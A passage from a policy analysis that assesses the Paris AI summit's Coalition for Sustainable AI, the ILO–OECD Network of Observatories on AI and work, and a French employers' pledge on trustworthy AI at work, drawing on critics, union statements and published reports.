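Within days of the launch, Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that AlgorithmWatch, the advocacy group they run, would not join the Coalition. They welcomed the sustainability of AI becoming a subject of international politics, but thought the founding document showed that the Coalition would "merely feign resolve" about the climate crisis, without any enforceable obligations. They would regard it as "window-dressing" until they saw proof that such initiatives lived up to their names. More fundamentally, they objected that the summit had accepted the race to build ever larger models and promised only to run them on cleaner power.

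The founders anticipated some of this. In the founding document, they argue that many organisations already work on AI and the environment, and that another effort could duplicate their work. A loose forum can connect them without creating another institution. It is also reasonable to argue that measurement should come first. As Le Hénanff said in New Delhi, "You can't improve what you can't measure", and a government can hardly limit the energy use of AI models before anyone agrees on how to count it. A voluntary body can also bring in Baidu and Nvidia, or Britain and Kenya, far sooner than a treaty could.

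Industry speakers added that companies have reason enough to save energy. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, told the New Delhi session that "being an AI company is turning into being a utility company", because such firms in effect turn electricity into text and compete on cost. He is probably right about the incentive, but it weakens the case for the Coalition as much as it strengthens it, since companies would save energy to cut costs even without the Coalition. They may also use the savings to sell more AI, so total electricity use could rise even as each answer takes less.

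The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a sharp rise in total consumption during the Coalition's first year. Data centres could use nearly 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, according to the India AI Impact Summit's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group*. DatacenterDynamics reported at the time of the launch that the industry was increasingly turning to gas and even coal. It would be unfair to blame a network with no budget for failing to reverse this in a year, but the figures support AlgorithmWatch's view that the problem is growing much faster than voluntary efforts to contain it.

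Measurements of AI's electricity use are still poor. In New Delhi, UNESCO's Tawfik Jelassi said that answering users' requests already takes "hundreds of gigawatt hours per year". The figure for data centres, three per cent of the world's electricity, is roughly a thousand times as much or more. Data centres do much besides running AI, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap, since Jelassi also said that more than a billion people use AI tools every day. His figure probably covers only one or a few chatbots. Outsiders have to rely on estimates like this because AI companies publish so little.

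Disclosure is therefore a fairer test of the Coalition than electricity use, because its members could publish their own figures now. One tool for disclosure is the AI Energy Score, which the French government announced at the Paris summit and which compares the energy use of more than 200 models. Hugging Face presents the results as star ratings and hopes that users will press developers to release more data. The ratings are relative, so a model can earn a high one because similar models use more energy.

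Resilio, a company that assesses the footprint of digital technology, is developing a more thorough method, which would cover a language model's life cycle with up to 16 environmental indicators. It aims to finish by the Geneva summit in 2027. The project needs data from companies at every stage, from chips to consumer apps. The Coalition's spring 2026 presentation listed only one company, the cloud provider Exoscale, as a confirmed participant, and others as still "in discussion".

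That is a poor result for a network of about 220 members that have all endorsed better reporting. "Feign" is too strong a word for people who produced a standards roadmap and helped with a well-designed competition, but AlgorithmWatch asked for proof and has received little. The Coalition could easily supply some by requiring companies to publish the electricity use of their AI services before it puts their logos on its website, though it would probably lose some members.

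## The network of observatories on AI and work

The ILO and the OECD run the Network of Observatories, the least visible of the three Paris initiatives. The network connects organisations that study how AI affects jobs and working conditions, and membership is voluntary.

### Too many surveys

There was plenty of research on AI and work before the summit. The ILO had its own observatory, which it wanted to make the leading international source on the subject. Germany had a national observatory, France had a research laboratory called LaborIA, and the OECD had been running a programme on AI, jobs and skills since 2020. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD, set out to collect real cases of AI in workplaces through its project *Future of Work AI observatory at the workplace* (2025).

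These bodies ask different people different questions, so their results are hard to combine. On the summit's first day, a British official presented a survey of about 1,000 employees in each of 12 countries and another 500 in Kenya. According to the slides in the Ministère du Travail's *Conférence internationale* (2025), "workers are optimistic about the impact of AI", because 72% thought it likely to improve their experience at work. But that figure covers only the 8,500 or so who already used AI at work or expected to within a year, and excludes nearly a third of the sample, who may well have been less keen.

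The results of an earlier OECD survey were much gloomier. Karamanli (2026) reports in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* that three in five workers in manufacturing and finance worried about losing their jobs to AI within ten years. Both results can be true, since people can like a tool and still fear that it will replace them. But a labour minister could cite just one of the surveys to argue that workers welcome AI, or that they dread it.

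### A voluntary platform with unexplained tiers

*AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026) sets out the network's aims more fully than the summit statement does. Members are supposed to cooperate, align their methods so that others can compare the results, and help spread AI's benefits more evenly. They include publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit organisations. They study AI in general as well as algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate workers.

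Aligned methods would be useful. The OECD asked more than 6,000 managers in six countries about algorithmic management and found that 55% of American firms monitor the content and tone of employees' calls or emails, according to Karamanli. The figure was 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. These figures are comparable because the OECD asked managers in every country the same questions. However, according to the programme in the Ministère du Travail's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), the OECD presented these results on the day of the British survey, so it had done the work before the network existed.

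It is harder to find out who belongs to the network. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that the country had joined, and described the network as a platform for "knowledge exchange, capacity-building, and dialogue". Officials from Germany, Britain, Italy and Brazil have spoken about their observatories' work at the network's events, but the programmes do not list its members. Kumar calls one member, the AI@Work Labs, "first-tier" but does not explain the tiers.

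Kumar also does not explain how the ILO and the OECD divide the work. Pairing them makes sense because the ILO covers most of the world and includes unions and employers alongside governments, while the OECD is good at running large surveys in rich countries.

### The employers' pledge

The French labour ministry (Ministère du Travail) used the same conference to gather support for a promise by employers. Its *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) has six objectives: social dialogue (talks between employers, workers and governments), investment in skills, health and safety, non-discrimination, privacy, and inclusion across companies and supply chains.

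Some of the companies' commitments are surprisingly strong. They commit to promoting social dialogue in decisions about AI, "including through collective bargaining", and agree that suppliers of AI systems should respect global labour standards, including living wages, for the people who prepare training data. But the companies also promise too much. For example, they undertake to "ensure AI eliminates biases in recruitment", which nobody knows how to do.

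UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, counts more than 70 employers among the signatories in *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining, training and supply* (2025). KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* mentions 29 signatories from Impact AI, a business network. The ministry's own copy does not name any. In place of the list, it has only a note in brackets, "here, logos of companies and organisations", as does the French version, the Ministère du Travail's *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance dans le monde* (2025). Employees can hardly hold their employer to a pledge if they do not know whether it signed.

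The companies mostly check their own progress. Each is supposed to develop a way of measuring it, with help from an international working group that was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. Their self-assessments "can be consolidated" into a collective report for the 2026 G7 summit in France. Companies are also asked to involve "stakeholders", which could include unions, in monitoring and audits, but the pledge does not appoint an outside auditor or set a penalty for doing nothing.

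It is unclear whether the working group finished the indicators or whether the G7 received a report. At a follow-up conference in February 2026, five months after the indicators were due, several companies spoke about using AI responsibly, but the programme had no item on the pledge.

The ministry also missed an easy opportunity to involve the Network of Observatories. The pledge cites the Coalition for Sustainable AI and an "AI Foundation launched at the Paris AI Summit", presumably Current AI, but not the network, whose members measure AI's effects on work and would have been the obvious choice to draw up the indicators.

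### One year on

That follow-up conference took place in Paris on 11 February 2026. According to the programme, the Ministères sociaux's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), the session on the network lasted an hour and three quarters. Sher Verick of the ILO reported on the network's first year, then seven speakers from Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and France presented their own work. Even without any discussion, the eight speakers would have had an average of only about 13 minutes each.

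The ministries do not seem to have published proceedings, so the programme is a better guide to who took part than to what they had achieved. Italy and Brazil were new, as only Germany, Britain and France had presented their observatories or surveys in 2025. The network, or at least the group of countries involved with it, had probably grown.

There is less sign of joint research. An earlier session included an OECD study of generative AI in small firms, an ILO study of AI in human resources and a European Commission report on digital monitoring. Each came from an organisation that already did such research, and none is listed in the programme as the network's work. Members may have compared notes or adjusted their questionnaires in ways a programme would not show, but a network meant to align methods should by now have a survey that several members ran the same way.

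### What the five labs have found

AI@Work Labs, a group of five research labs, is the part of the network with the fullest published account. Inria, France's national institute for digital science, coordinates the group. Anaya Kumar, who leads the project at Inria, wrote its first annual report, *AI@Work Labs* (2026). The report appeared on the OECD's AI website the day before the conference, with a disclaimer that the opinions were not necessarily the OECD's.

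Kumar describes the wider network as mostly "top-down" and statistical, and the labs as a complement to it. A survey can show how many warehouses use software to set the pace of work, but it is less good at showing what workers do when the pace is impossible, or whether they dare to complain. The labs therefore study particular workplaces through interviews, observation and case studies, and try to follow changes over time. They are especially interested in workers who are not managers, because Kumar thinks technical and managerial views dominate existing research.

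| Lab | Country | Set up | Main backers | Methods include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaborIA | France | 2021 | Labour ministry and Inria | Field observation, interviews, case studies |
| Institute for the Future of Work | Britain | 2019 | Foundations, government departments, research council | Case studies, randomised trials, indexes |
| Obvia | Canada | 2018 | Quebec's public research funds | Interviews, focus groups, literature reviews |
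| AI Institute of LNCC | Brazil | 2023 | Science ministry | Interviews, surveys, data analysis |
| AI Social Impact Lab, NASK | Poland | 2025 | Digital ministry | Interviews, surveys, automated text analysis |

Kumar calls sociology the labs' common anchor, but the Brazilian institute's listed expertise is in computer science, modelling, biology, mathematics and engineering. None of the five labs is in Africa or Asia, and the group hopes to recruit new ones there. Kumar also writes that all five have taken part since February 2024, when the Polish lab did not yet exist. The year is probably a mistake for 2025, since the conference programme describes the group as a product of the summit.

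The annual report contains little new research on workers. Kumar reviewed studies published since 2021, then surveyed and interviewed the labs about themselves. Kumar found that studies of employees mostly look at individuals at a single moment, while management research concentrates on performance. Much less is known about how AI changes power and everyday routines in a workplace over several years. These gaps are a useful guide to what the labs should study, though Kumar has an obvious interest in finding ones they can fill.

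In the survey, the labs reported limited resources and difficulty finding international partners, and several had trouble getting public and private organisations to take part in research. The last problem is serious because the group's method depends on access to workplaces. Employers who treat their staff badly are presumably the least likely to admit sociologists, so the labs' case studies may make AI at work look better than it is.

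Most of the report's findings about work come from studies that the labs did separately:

- NASK and the ILO built an index of how exposed different jobs are to generative AI. Clerical jobs came out as the most exposed, along with highly digitised professional ones.
- The Institute for the Future of Work documented a rapid shift in Britain towards jobs that require technology skills.
- LaborIA studied generative AI in art schools and recommended it as an aid to creativity, not a substitute.

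The index comes closest to the cooperation the network was meant to encourage, because a member lab worked on it with one of the network's two operators. But Kumar does not credit the network with the index. Comparisons between countries, joint projects and long-term studies of workers' experience are still only planned.

### Do workers need evidence or rights?

Union speakers at both conferences mostly asked for things the network cannot provide. Eric Manzi of the International Trade Union Confederation said in Paris that the results of AI at work "are not predetermined" and depend on how people manage the change, according to Scoop's *AI Action Summit*. The confederation wanted a say for unions in how employers introduce AI, human oversight of decisions about jobs and pay, and stronger national and international regulation.

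The day after the 2026 conference, the French confederation Force Ouvrière issued a blunter statement, *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, whose full title ends with the question "enfin des actes ?" ("action at last?"). The confederation asked for a French law and an EU directive to strictly regulate AI in the workplace, and for support for workers' rights to information, consultation and expert advice. The statement did not mention the network, although the confederation's representative had spoken at the event where the network reported on its first year. UNI welcomed the employers' pledge but called it "not a replacement for regulation".

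These unions argue that information is not enough when employers can still decide alone, though none of them objects to research. A good study of stress in monitored call centres is of limited use to workers whose employer can install the same software without talking to them.

The organisers reply that governments, employers and unions will negotiate better if they agree on the facts, which are still uncertain. According to the ILO, its director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, told the Paris summit that he expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. In *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 G7 summit, he argues that the central question is how to manage the transformation of work so that it advances decent work and social justice. Kumar likewise presents the labs' research as evidence for social dialogue, including collective bargaining. Some evidence suggests that dialogue itself is valuable.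 Karamanli reports that workers who receive training and are consulted about new technology seem more positive about AI's effect on their work, though this may be partly because good employers do both.

Obvia, the Canadian lab, has come closest to combining the two. In 2023 its researchers published a guide to negotiating algorithmic management, and three of them are helping twelve trade unions deal with AI. This is probably the most practical project in Kumar's report. It also somewhat supports the unions' case, because a negotiating guide is only useful to people who can negotiate.

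### Has anyone used it?

General web searches for the network's name in English and French found no law, collective agreement or government policy that cites it. The searches did not cover legal databases or news archives, so a citation may exist, but the network has not become a standard source.

A stronger sign of the network's obscurity is its absence from a report on the OECD's role written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Marietta Karamanli, a French member of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, wrote the report to accompany a draft resolution on AI and the future of work, which an Assembly committee adopted on 8 September 2026. She describes about a dozen of the OECD's AI tools and programmes, from a catalogue of national policies to a monitor of AI incidents, but never mentions the Network of Observatories or the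 Paris summit. A lack of contact is unlikely to explain the omission, because Karamanli met OECD officials twice in Paris, and in December 2025 her committee heard from Angelica Salvi Del Pero, the OECD adviser who chaired the session on the network two months later.

The draft resolution contains much of what the unions want. It calls on governments to ensure that no employer hires, disciplines or dismisses anyone based solely on an automated decision. It also calls for an assessment, with workers' involvement, before an employer introduces AI that could significantly affect them. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so unions would still need national laws to enforce these protections.

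To get better evidence, the committee also suggests that the OECD work with the ILO, unions, employers and research institutes on a common framework for assessing AI's impact on work, which would distinguish "supportive" uses from "alienating" ones. It also suggests a scorecard for comparing countries, with measures such as the share of organisations that involved workers in introducing AI. These ideas are sensible, but they overlap heavily with what the ILO and the OECD had already agreed to do through the network. If the network had produced even a rough scorecard in its first eighteen months, the committee could have asked governments to use it.
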